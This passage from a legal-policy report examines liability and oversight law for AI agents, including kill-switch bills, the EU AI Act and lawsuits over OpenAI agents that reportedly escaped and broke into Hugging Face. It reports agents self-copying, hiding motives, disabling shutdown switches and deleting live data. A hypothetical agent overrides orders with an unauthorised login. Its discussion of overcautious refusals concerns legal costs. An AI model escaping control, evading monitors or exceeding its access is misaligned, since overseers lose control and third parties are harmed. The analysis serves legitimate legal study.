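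The Senate passed Nicola's bill on 6 May. Six days later, a House committee unanimously rejected it, though the same committee had unanimously approved Miller's bill. Nicola had argued that the rejected bill was about "keeping powerful tools under human control". The Columbia Missourian reports that Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, objected to the bill's wide range of unrelated mandates, and that the state chamber of commerce complained of drafting errors.

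NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, criticized the clause on ethical training. It argued that companies that invest in safety would face the same liability as companies that do nothing. This is right only if the bill imposes strict liability, and even then a developer whose agent causes fewer accidents would owe damages less often.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides control between the maker of a high-risk system and the business that uses it. The maker must design the system so that people can oversee it while it runs. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when something is wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

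The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use when it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A large company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

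None of this requires the system to carry out every instruction. If recruitment software rejects an applicant, the recruiter must be able to interview her anyway, but need not be able to make the software recommend her. An agent that refuses an order could likewise meet the legal requirements, as long as its overseer can disregard the refusal and get the work done another way.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and safety components in the supply of water. An agent that takes orders for chemicals is probably not on the list, but if the distributor also used it to assign drivers' shifts based on their past behaviour, that second use would be. Lawmakers listed the uses they worried about, and the list leaves out some agents that could injure people.

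The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the technical standards that companies needed were late, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

The argument for these duties is that a trained person can catch mistakes before they hurt anyone. The usual objection is that reviewers stop looking. To address this, the Act requires makers to help overseers stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. But a reviewer who has already approved 400 correct loads that week may stop checking carefully even if they know about the bias.

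### A switch for the developer and the state

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a U.S. House bill aimed at the companies behind the largest models. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It would cover a system if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, the company offers it to others as a service, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

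Such a company would have to keep the technical ability to stop its model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order it to take proportionate steps, including a shutdown. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for most breaches and $20 million a day for breaching the rules on emergency orders.

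The distributor would have no duties under this bill, but it could suddenly lose its agent because the same model had done harm somewhere else. When writing its rules, the department would have to consider both the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder measures than a shutdown, such as slowing a model down or moving the work that depends on it to a backup system.

In the Office of Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, Moran argues that humans must "keep the capability to control the technology we build". Semafor doubts that a kill switch will be easy to build, because models may copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the switch, and developers have already caught them trying all three. This is another reason to put the switch outside the model, though even there it would not stop an escaped copy or a model that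 anyone can download and run.

The bill's main duty does not require obedience, since an agent can refuse orders and still let people switch it off. But companies must also report certain incidents within 15 days, and the definition of "loss of control" includes an AI system acting "contrary to the instruction" of its developer or operator in a high-stakes context. The bill does not say that this instruction must be lawful, although it says that instructions to shut down must be.

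Suppose a waterworks tells its agent to hide a contamination reading from the regulator, and the agent refuses. The agent has then acted contrary to its operator's instruction in critical infrastructure. The developer could reply that it trained the agent to refuse such orders, and that a loss of control requires the system to pursue a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. If a court or the department rejected this argument, the refusal would be a reportable incident and might prompt a government order. Congress could prevent this by inserting "lawful" before "instruction".

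### A switch for the network

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September 2026, is for organisations that have agents on their networks, including agents they do not own. For example, a supplier's purchasing agent might log into a distributor's order system. The distributor has no authority over the supplier's software, but it can decide whether to give that software access.

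NIST would have a year to write standards on how to find and list such agents, verify who built and runs them, and monitor them. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026) adds that organisations should be able to "allow, deny, or revoke" an agent's access and actions at any time. An agent that refused to dispatch a load would not conflict with these standards, because being able to deny an agent access does not let an organisation force it to act.

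According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. The standards might also affect lawsuits, because courts often accept published standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires. The injured driver's lawyer could then ask why the distributor kept no list of its agents and had no quick way to cut one off.

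Gottheimer argues that agents are hard to stop because nobody can see all the agents in their networks. His supporters include Palo Alto Networks, which sells network security, and GoDaddy and Infoblox, which sell services connected to internet domain names. Infoblox praised the bill for promoting standards based on the domain name system. These companies know the problem well, but they would gain customers from the solution. The bill's prospects are uncertain, since other AI bills have made little progress in this Congress, according to Axios.

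### Loyalty to the user

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate discussion draft from June, is the only bill that comes close to requiring AI agents to obey their users. It would let people appoint an agent to shop, post or manage accounts for them on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers, and withdraw the agent's authority at any time. The company that offers the agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and could remove the company from the register.

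When managing the user's affairs, the agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or act inconsistently with the user's "directions or reasonable expectations". It must show the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep records of what it does, and get specific permission before handing its authority to another agent. The user cannot waive these duties, even by agreeing to the company's terms.

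In his office's summary of the *AI AGENT Act*, Mark Warner argues that an agent with access to someone's email and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", as a lawyer or trustee would. A shopping agent would breach this duty if it overpaid because a platform favoured the seller.

Suppose a restaurant owner tells his agent to post 200 fake reviews of his restaurant. The draft has no exception for unlawful directions, whereas a human legal agent has to follow only lawful instructions. The AI agent's provider would still have good arguments for letting it refuse. The draft forbids an agent to manage accounts against the user's directions, and an agent that posts nothing has arguably not managed the account at all. Also, a prudent person would not post fake reviews, and a user can hardly have a *reasonable* expectation that his agent will commit fraud.

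A provider would find it harder to defend refusing a lawful request. If its terms let its agent decline to buy hunting knives, a user who wanted one could argue that the refusal defeats his reasonable expectations and that the terms cannot override them. The provider could again reply that declining to act is not managing an account. The FTC would have to settle the question when it wrote the rules.

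The duties are owed to the user, so they give third parties little protection. An agent that cheats a seller to get its user a bargain may have followed the user's directions perfectly. Platforms could shut out agents that repeatedly helped with fraud, but the seller would have to rely on other laws for compensation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Warner's bill does not specify who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation. The bill gives the user control without settling who pays for harm, whereas the Ohio bill requires the owner to control the system and makes the owner responsible for the harm it causes.

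Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* objects that the draft depends on some things that are not yet in place, including privacy and security protections. Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. All three federal bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

### Supervision without obedience

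The texts differ mainly in whom they protect. The Ohio, Missouri and EU texts call for supervision to protect people an AI system might hurt, and those people are often safer if the agent refuses a dangerous order. Warner's text calls for loyalty in order to protect the person giving the orders, so a refusal needs a justification.

| Text | Who must have control | What the duty is | Would an agent that refuses unlawful orders comply? |
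|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio HB 469 | Anyone with authority over the system | Supervise it | Yes, if people still supervise it |
| Missouri HB 1746, as amended | Deployers and developers | Supervise it, for example by following NIST's framework | Yes, if people still supervise it |
| EU AI Act | Makers and deployers of high-risk systems | Supervise it and be able to stop it | Yes, if people can set the refusal aside |
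| AI Kill Switch Act | Large developers, on federal orders in an emergency | Be able to stop it | Yes, but the refusal might be a reportable incident |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisations with agents on their networks | Find it and be able to stop it (voluntary for most) | Yes |
| AI AGENT Act | The user | Make it loyal to the user's directions | Probably, but the draft has no express exception |

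A duty to supervise agents could still lead owners, in practice, to require that agents always obey. An owner has to show a court that it was in control, and it is easier to show that an agent follows instructions than that it refuses the right ones. A cautious distributor might therefore ask for an agent that never refuses. That would be a mistake under the Ohio bill, which calls for safeguards against foreseeable risks, because an agent that refuses a hurried manager is one such safeguard.

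An agent that overrides its instructions would do much worse under these texts. If it cancels the manager's order and writes to the customer, it acts without the approval of anyone supervising it. An agent that did the same to a consumer's account would breach Warner's duty of loyalty unless the consumer could reasonably have expected it. If the agent that wrote to the customer hid its actions from a monitoring system, the concealment alone could be a reportable incident under the AI Kill Switch Act, even if its warning to the customer was true.

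## Who pays when an agent overrides its instructions?

Judges and legislators have so far rejected the defense that a company's software was to blame and the company was not. If the ordering agent cancels a delivery that the manager told it to send, the chemical distributor is unlikely to avoid liability just by saying that the agent acted on its own, even though that is true. A company can still argue that it took reasonable care and could not have foreseen what its agent did. If the agent's act would be a crime only when someone intended it, there may be nobody to convict.

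### Blaming the software

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline's chatbot suggested he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking. Employees later told him he could not, and he took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, reproduces the tribunal's reply. In effect, the tribunal said, the airline was treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which was "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was just part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on its website. (Later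 accounts often attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to Air Canada, but it was the tribunal's summary.)

Moffatt's win depended on more than the chatbot being wrong. *It was my chatbot not me*, by the Canadian law firm Lerners, lists the tribunal's findings: the airline owed him a duty of care, its chatbot's statement was inaccurate, the airline had been negligent, and he had relied on the statement and lost money. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could have contested the finding of negligence. The decision does not bind other courts.

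A German court reached a similar result in a case about Google, whose AI Overviews (summaries that appear with search results) had wrongly linked two publishers to scams. Google relied on the "host privilege", which generally protects a company that stores other people's content until it learns that the content is unlawful. The Munich Regional Court rejected this defence on 28 May 2026. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the court's reasons: the summaries were newly worded, they contained claims that appeared in no source, and victims would otherwise have no remedy. Canadian Lawyer's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* explains that victims could not sue the source websites, because those websites had never made the false claims.

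The court also rejected the argument that users should check the answers themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The court issued a preliminary injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. The trade magazine Security Management reports that Google will appeal, so a higher court may disagree.

Neither company wanted its system to produce the false statement. The judges asked who ran the system and presented its output to the public, and did not require that anyone had approved the particular sentence. This reasoning easily covers an agent that writes to customers from the distributor's own address.

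### California's ban and what it leaves

California has put the same idea into section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, which lawyers usually call AB 316, after the bill that created it. The law, which took effect in January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's harm.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) acknowledged that no defendant had yet won with this argument. Legislators wanted to rule it out before a court accepted it, and cited Air Canada's attempt as a warning. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that judges might exclude any evidence about the AI, even if it helped show who or what had caused the harm. According to the California Legislature's final summary, the Senate then amended the bill to preserve other defences.

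Suppose the distributor has told its agent to check every load, the agent skips one check, and the driver breathes in fumes. In California, the distributor cannot reply that the agent acted autonomously, but it can still dispute three things:

- **Causation.** A drum had a cracked seal and would have leaked even after a check.
- **Foreseeability.** The agent had checked 40,000 loads in a row, and nothing suggested that it would stop.
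- **Other people's fault.** The developer changed the agent's behaviour with an overnight update.

The foreseeability argument is close to the one that California bans. Both may rest on the same logs, which show that nobody told the agent to skip the check, but the permitted argument is about what the distributor knew, tested and monitored. The law firm Baker Botts therefore advises companies to keep test results, monitoring logs and evidence of human oversight. It also stresses that AB 316 does not create strict liability, and that the law applies even to a deployer with little insight into how the model works.

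An owner whose agent disobeyed thus has to defend itself by showing how well it supervised the agent. That defence is weaker after the first failure, because once the agent has skipped one check, the distributor can hardly call a second skipped check unforeseeable. It therefore has to fix the agent, restrict it or stop using it for hazardous loads.

### When the owner loses its own data

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live data that the company PocketOS used in its business. PocketOS had deployed the agent itself, so the loss fell first on PocketOS as the owner.

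AB 316 helps an owner in this position only if the owner sues someone else. The developer could not argue that the agent had deleted the data autonomously, but it could argue that the owner was partly to blame, for example because the owner let the agent delete live data or kept no separate backup. If a jury put 60% of the fault on the owner, the owner could recover at most $200,000 of a $500,000 loss.

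The developer's contract usually caps liability at twelve months' fees, which could reduce what the owner can recover much further, and companies cannot claim under the European product liability directive. An owner in this position will therefore usually bear most of the loss.

If the deleted data also belonged to the owner's customers, they could sue the owner. In California, the owner could not argue in its defense that the agent had acted on its own.

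### When a stranger is the victim

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 harmed a company that had not chosen to use the agents. OpenAI had both developed and deployed them, so it had no customer to share the blame. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only days later, from Hugging Face.

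California's own AI safety law did not cover the break-in, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill and signed a narrower one. The state's lawsuit relies on older laws that have nothing to do with AI:

- **Public nuisance** covers conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers a whole community. Bonta argues that OpenAI created one by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards.
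- **The Unfair Competition Law** bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled users and the public about how safely it ran its tests.

Neither theory requires the state to show that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack anyone. The complaint dismisses "rogue" AI systems as a science fiction fantasy and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, removed protections it puts in its public models, and "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. On this account, OpenAI did wrong by running the tests that way, and the agents' later decisions hardly matter.

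Much therefore depends on what OpenAI knew before July. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But incidents that happened after the attack, or that OpenAI discovered only afterward, cannot show that it should have foreseen the attack. Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) mentions earlier cases involving the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, which would be better evidence if OpenAI knew about them before the attack.

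OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for detecting agents that depart from its instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, but the complaint accuses it of stonewalling.

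The point about other labs could hurt OpenAI as much as help it. If every lab knows that agents may escape, an escape is easier to foresee. Following an industry's usual practice is not a complete defence in negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried good radios then, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

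#### What California could win

Bonta wants a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. He also wants penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the penalties would total at most $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But courts can count misleading statements instead. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants.

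The court order may matter more than the money, because a judge could require OpenAI to monitor its agents and contain them better. That one company would then have a legal duty to control its agents, even if Congress had not passed a shutdown bill.

The nuisance claim is uncertain. California courts have read public nuisance broadly, and in 2017 an appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for home use. Oklahoma's supreme court read it narrowly in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, reasoning that nuisance law should not regulate how companies make and sell products. OpenAI could argue that California has similarly stretched an old rule to cover software testing.

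Even a complete victory would not compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim. California also limits negligence claims for purely financial loss. In 2019, its supreme court held that businesses near a gas leak could not recover the income they lost when residents moved away. Hugging Face would have a stronger claim if it could show that the agents had damaged its property, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

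A public interest law nonprofit has also sued over the same attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Four more nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other things that agents did without human intervention, such as bypassing a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. The nonprofits want a court order but no damages. California lets private plaintiffs sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, though its supreme court has accepted an organisation's diverted staff time as a loss.

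### Crimes that need intent

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. If a user tells an agent to break into a competitor's server, the user has that intent. Criminal law has long held that an adult who sends a small child to steal is the thief, and the same reasoning works for software.

American law can convict a company of a crime, but normally prosecutors must find an employee who committed the crime for the company's benefit and attribute it to the company. This does not work when an agent breaks into servers to finish some other task, because no person intended the break-in. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what several employees knew. That approach might prove that a company knew its models were dangerous, but not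 that anyone intended to enter Hugging Face's servers.

The gap also affects victims. The hacking statute lets them sue for damages, but they must show a violation, which usually depends on intent. The statute does not allow such suits over negligent software design, so a victim who blames a badly designed agent needs some other law.

Gabriel Weil, quoted by Stanciuc, warned that "no one could be liable under current law" for such conduct. This is convincing for crimes that require intent. For civil claims it depends on the facts, since a careless company can be liable for negligence whatever it intended. But if a company takes every reasonable precaution and its agent still breaks into a stranger's system and causes a purely financial loss, the stranger would have to bear that loss. Nobody has committed a crime or been negligent, and negligence law may not cover that kind of loss anyway.

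### Four answers to the gap

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability laws work better. In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that company executives had already signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Hugging Face cannot enforce a morally binding promise in court. Lawsuits can replace regulation only if victims can win them, and the rules on intent and financial loss make that difficult.

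The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has refused to treat agents as independent actors, the same answer Air Canada got. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices, along with state tort law, could help hold AI companies accountable. He praised the common law's ability to adapt to new situations but also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

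Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy propose a narrower change in their AI Agent Accountability Act. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as imposing criminal and civil liability on both operators and developers when agents hack. Before introducing it, Hawley said that it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Someone is reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it anyway without justification. The outcome of a case like the one against OpenAI could depend on this standard. If OpenAI ignored signs that its agents had escaped, it may have been reckless, but if it merely missed them, it was at most negligent.

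A recklessness test, like the common-law rule on dangerous dogs, gives a company a reason not to read its agents' logs, since the logs may later be used to prove that it knew of the danger. The bill could reduce this problem if courts ask whether a developer put *reasonable* limits on its model's hacking skills, which is how Stanciuc describes the developer's duty. A company that never read the logs would have trouble showing that its limits were reasonable.

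Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further by making a developer liable even if it had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, so a developer would gain nothing by failing to look for problems.

The draft fits the break-in well because OpenAI ran the agents itself. It fits less well if a distributor gives its agent an unneeded administrator password, and the agent uses the password to enter a supplier's system. The distributor could have prevented this most easily. Holding the developer liable would do little to make the distributor more careful unless the developer could recover part of the money from the distributor.

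### Whom would jurors blame?

A juror may still blame the AI even though AB 316 bars the defendant from doing so. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to that blame when the law does not recognize it.

In the study, 199 Americans recruited online acted as mock jurors. Each judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping scam that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and an AI system that deleted business data. The parties were the victim, the user who prompted the AI, and the company that provided it. The study's term for this company is "deployer", but its role is closer to the ordering agent's developer, while the distributor's role is closer to the user's.

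The jurors first divided the fault among these three parties and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. In the last round, the jurors learned how their percentages would affect the money.

Among the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both cases they judged, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. Participants blamed the AI in 97 verdicts overall, and did so much more often in the data deletion case (37% of verdicts) than in the weight-loss case (about 10%).

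When the AI was no longer available to blame, the company often did not take over the AI's whole share. In 71 of the 97 verdicts (73%), some of it went to the user, the victim or both:

- only the user in 31 verdicts,
- only the victim in 23,
- both in 17.

Arithmetic explains much of this. If one party drops out and a juror scales up everyone else's share to reach 100%, the victim's share rises even though the juror has not changed their mind about the victim. After allowing for this, 26 of 95 verdicts (27%) still shifted toward the victim or the user.

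Three jurors in the manuscript case each initially assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then reassigned the AI's 15% differently. The last column shows how much of a $100,000 loss the victim could recover if a court deducted the victim's own share.

| What the juror did with the AI's 15% | Victim | Company | User | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
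| Gave it all to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Spread it in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| Raised the victim's and user's shares and cut the company's | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

Compared with the first juror's verdict, the third's would leave the victim with $15,000 less, save the company $25,000, and cost the user $10,000 more. If real jurors decided the same way after an override, a business in the distributor's position would have more reason to control its agent, and the developer would have less.

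Real trials may go differently, because these participants read short descriptions, heard no lawyers and did not deliberate. In two of the four cases, the company in the story also did not contribute to the harm, so a juror who spared it was not obviously wrong.

Employer liability would prevent much of the shift, because a court adds an employee's share of the fault to the employer's. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court treated the employer as 64% at fault, so the victim could collect the whole award from it. Pennsylvania allows this when a defendant's share is above 60%.

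The researchers propose a different remedy, which would let victims collect everything they are owed from any company or user that deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. This protects a victim when the user has no money, but it does not help when jurors shift blame to the victim, as they did in 23 of the verdicts without also shifting any to the user.

Under such a rule, jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company to get the victim paid. The experiment showed only slight signs of this. Among jurors who learned of a rule with a sharp threshold, 10 of 258 verdicts crossed the threshold in the last round, compared with 3 of 131 among the other jurors.

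### An override that prevents harm

So far, the agent's override has made things worse. Now suppose the agent openly refuses to dispatch the lorry without a check, and the manager then loads it by hand. The agent sees from the order that two of the products react with each other and warns him, but he ignores the warning. The agent then uses a login it has no permission to use, enters the haulage firm's system and tells the driver to stop and get out. A drum has already begun to leak. The driver is unhurt, but the haulage firm loses $8,000 of business and spends $12,000 investigating the intrusion.

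The haulage firm wants $20,000 from the distributor. The distributor is unlikely to avoid paying by arguing that the agent acted on its own, so its lawyer might argue that the agent was right. Tort law has two forms of this defence, which is called necessity.

Public necessity protects someone who damages property to avert a disaster that threatens many people. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), San Francisco's chief magistrate had blown up a house to stop a fire from spreading, and California's supreme court held that he owed its owner nothing. Private necessity protects someone who damages property to save a particular person or their property, but the rescuer generally has to pay for the damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves threw it against the dock. Minnesota's supreme court thought the crew had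 acted sensibly, but made the ship's owner pay $500 for the damage.

The distributor might owe the haulage firm nothing if the fumes threatened a whole neighbourhood, but it would probably owe the $20,000 if they threatened only the driver. Even then, the defence could protect it from punitive damages.

The distributor would have difficulty establishing necessity, which usually requires that there was no reasonable lawful alternative. If the agent could have alerted the safety officer or telephoned the haulage firm, it did not need to break into anything. The defence would fail for most overrides, because an agent that can act can usually also warn someone.

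The defence also depends on what the person who acted reasonably believed. The manager believed the load was safe, and the law does not recognise beliefs in software. A court could avoid this problem by treating the agent like a human dispatcher. If necessity justified a dispatcher's act, the dispatcher committed no wrong for which the employer could be vicariously liable. It would be odd to hold the distributor liable for the agent's act while ignoring the agent's good reasons for it. But the court would then have to decide whether a careful person with the same information would have done the same, and it has no established standard for that.

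The distributor's hardest problem is that its own manager caused the emergency. Courts are reluctant to accept a necessity defence from someone who carelessly created the danger, and the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, also limits the defence for people who recklessly or negligently caused it. Necessity therefore protects the owner least when the agent is correcting the owner's mistake, which is when a protective override is most useful.

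Even without a necessity defence, the distributor comes out ahead in this case, because it pays $20,000 and avoids a claim for the driver's injuries that might have reached $1 million. But it also has to pay when the agent overrides its instructions by mistake. If each intrusion costs $20,000 and one in 25 prevents a $1 million injury, the distributor spends $500,000 to avoid $1 million. If only one in 100 does, it spends $2 million to avoid the same amount. The defence would save it little in either case, because nearly all of the cost comes from mistaken intrusions.

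The distributor could get most of the benefit more cheaply by giving the agent a direct line to the safety officer and the officer the power to stop any lorry. The agent would then have reason to intervene only if the officer failed to answer.

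## Who pays when an agent refuses an instruction?

If a chemical distributor's ordering agent refuses to dispatch a load without a hazard check, the distributor usually bears the cost of the delay, because developers' contracts seldom cover lost profits. Someone injured because the chemicals never arrived will often have no claim, since the law rarely makes anyone pay for failing to act. But if the manager ships the load anyway and it leaks, the distributor pays for the damage, and the agent's refusal becomes evidence against the distributor.

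### What a human dispatcher has to obey

Under section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's restatement on agency, a legal agent must follow all lawful instructions from the principal, or from people he has put in charge, about the work she does for him. She has no duty to follow unlawful ones.

Whether the manager's order is lawful depends on the load. American transport rules forbid carriers to load certain chemicals together, such as cyanides and acids that would produce a poisonous gas, so a dispatcher may refuse to book that load. If the products are compatible and the hazard check is only a company rule, the manager's order is probably lawful, even if unwise, and she breaches her duty by refusing. But she has to decide without knowing which kind of load it is, because she would learn that from the check.

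Obeying orders does not protect an employee from liability. If she carelessly ships a dangerous load, the injured driver can sue her as well as her employer. Anyone who wilfully or recklessly breaks the federal rules on hazardous materials can go to prison for up to five years, or up to ten if the release injures or kills someone. A legal agent can also give up her authority at any time by telling the principal, even if she had promised to stay.

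Most American employers can dismiss staff for almost any reason, but many states make an exception for employees who refuse to break the law. In *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985), a deckhand said his employer had fired him for refusing to pump a boat's bilges into the water, which the Coast Guard had told him was illegal. The Texas Supreme Court let him sue but required him to prove that his refusal was the only reason he was fired. Federal law also protects lorry drivers who refuse to drive when that would break a safety rule or when they reasonably fear a serious injury.

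*TransAm Trucking v. Administrative Review Board* (2016) tested the limits of that protection. A driver's trailer brakes froze on a winter night, and the heater in his cab failed. His employer told him to stay with the trailer or drag it along. He unhitched it and drove off to get warm, and the employer fired him. A federal appeals court ruled for the driver. Judge Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, dissented, arguing that the statute protected only drivers who refused to operate a vehicle, whereas this driver had operated his in a way his employer had forbidden.

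Soldiers have less room to refuse, because American military law presumes that an order is lawful and a soldier who disobeys takes the risk of being wrong. But a soldier must disobey an order that is obviously criminal. In *United States v. Calley* (1973), a military appeals court upheld the murder conviction of an officer who said he had killed villagers at My Lai on orders.

### No sentence to fear and no job to protect

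These rules give a human dispatcher her own reasons to refuse. The distributor can offer her a bonus for shipping the load, but she could still go to prison for it. If she refuses, the law may protect her job.

An AI agent has no such reasons. It refuses only if someone has trained or configured it to. If it does refuse, the distributor can replace it the next morning with a more obedient one, and no retaliation law forbids this. The distributor may therefore lose a safeguard it never had to pay for when it replaces its dispatchers with software.

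Many human dispatchers obey bad orders because they need the income and do not want to argue with their manager. An agent with no job to protect could refuse the same order every time. Whether the distributor's agent is easier or harder to misuse than a human dispatcher depends on what the developer trained it to do.

### When the owner loses the sale

Suppose the agent mistakenly refuses a harmless order, and the distributor loses its $20,000 profit. The loss is purely financial, so a negligence claim against the developer will probably fail. The distributor has to rely on its contract.

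The contract is unlikely to help. A typical developer promises access to its service, perhaps with a minimum percentage of time online, but not that the agent will accept a particular order, so an agent that refuses every order can still meet that promise. Developers also commonly supply their software "as is", and American commercial law generally lets a seller disclaim implied promises of quality if the disclaimer is easy to notice. A $20,000 claim is within the developer's $60,000 liability cap, but a separate clause often excludes lost profits.

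The distributor has a better claim if the developer made a specific promise, such as that the agent would wrongly refuse no more than 1% of orders with a valid safety data sheet. Even then, the remedy may be small. If the contract provides for a refund of 10% of the monthly fee, the distributor receives $500 for a month in which it may have lost several sales. The distributor would benefit much more from having a qualified person review the refusal quickly.

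If the agent was right to refuse, the distributor has hardly any claim, because a court is unlikely to award it the profit on an illegal shipment. If the order also broke the developer's usage policy, the distributor may itself be in breach of contract.

The distributor may also owe its customer money. Suppose the agent confirms a waterworks' order for disinfectant and then refuses to dispatch it, and the waterworks pays another supplier $8,000 more at short notice. The distributor probably owes that $8,000, because a seller who fails to deliver is generally liable even if it was careful. The distributor would be excused if delivery had become illegal, but not if its software was too cautious. It should therefore have the agent raise any objections before confirming an order.

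### When someone is hurt because nothing was sent

Suppose the waterworks cannot find another supplier in time, and people who drink the water fall ill. They might want to sue the distributor for failing to deliver, but negligence law generally distinguishes between creating a danger and failing to remove one. A stranger who watches a swimmer drown is usually not liable, even if he had a rope. Courts hesitate to force people to help others, and if fifty people were on the beach, it would be hard to say which of them should pay.

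In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), New York's highest court applied similar reasoning to a business. A water company had agreed with a city to supply its fire hydrants. When a building caught fire, the company failed to provide enough water, and the fire destroyed a nearby warehouse. The court held that the company owed the warehouse's owner nothing because it had only withheld a benefit. The court also worried about making a supplier liable to everyone who might have benefited from its contract.

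The main exception is for someone who takes on a protective task and leads others to rely on it. In *Florence v. Goldberg* (1978), a mother had seen a police crossing guard at a busy junction every day for two weeks, so she let her young son walk to school without her. One day the guard was ill, the police sent no replacement, and a taxi hit the boy. The same New York court held the city liable, because the police had taken on the task and the mother had relied on them.

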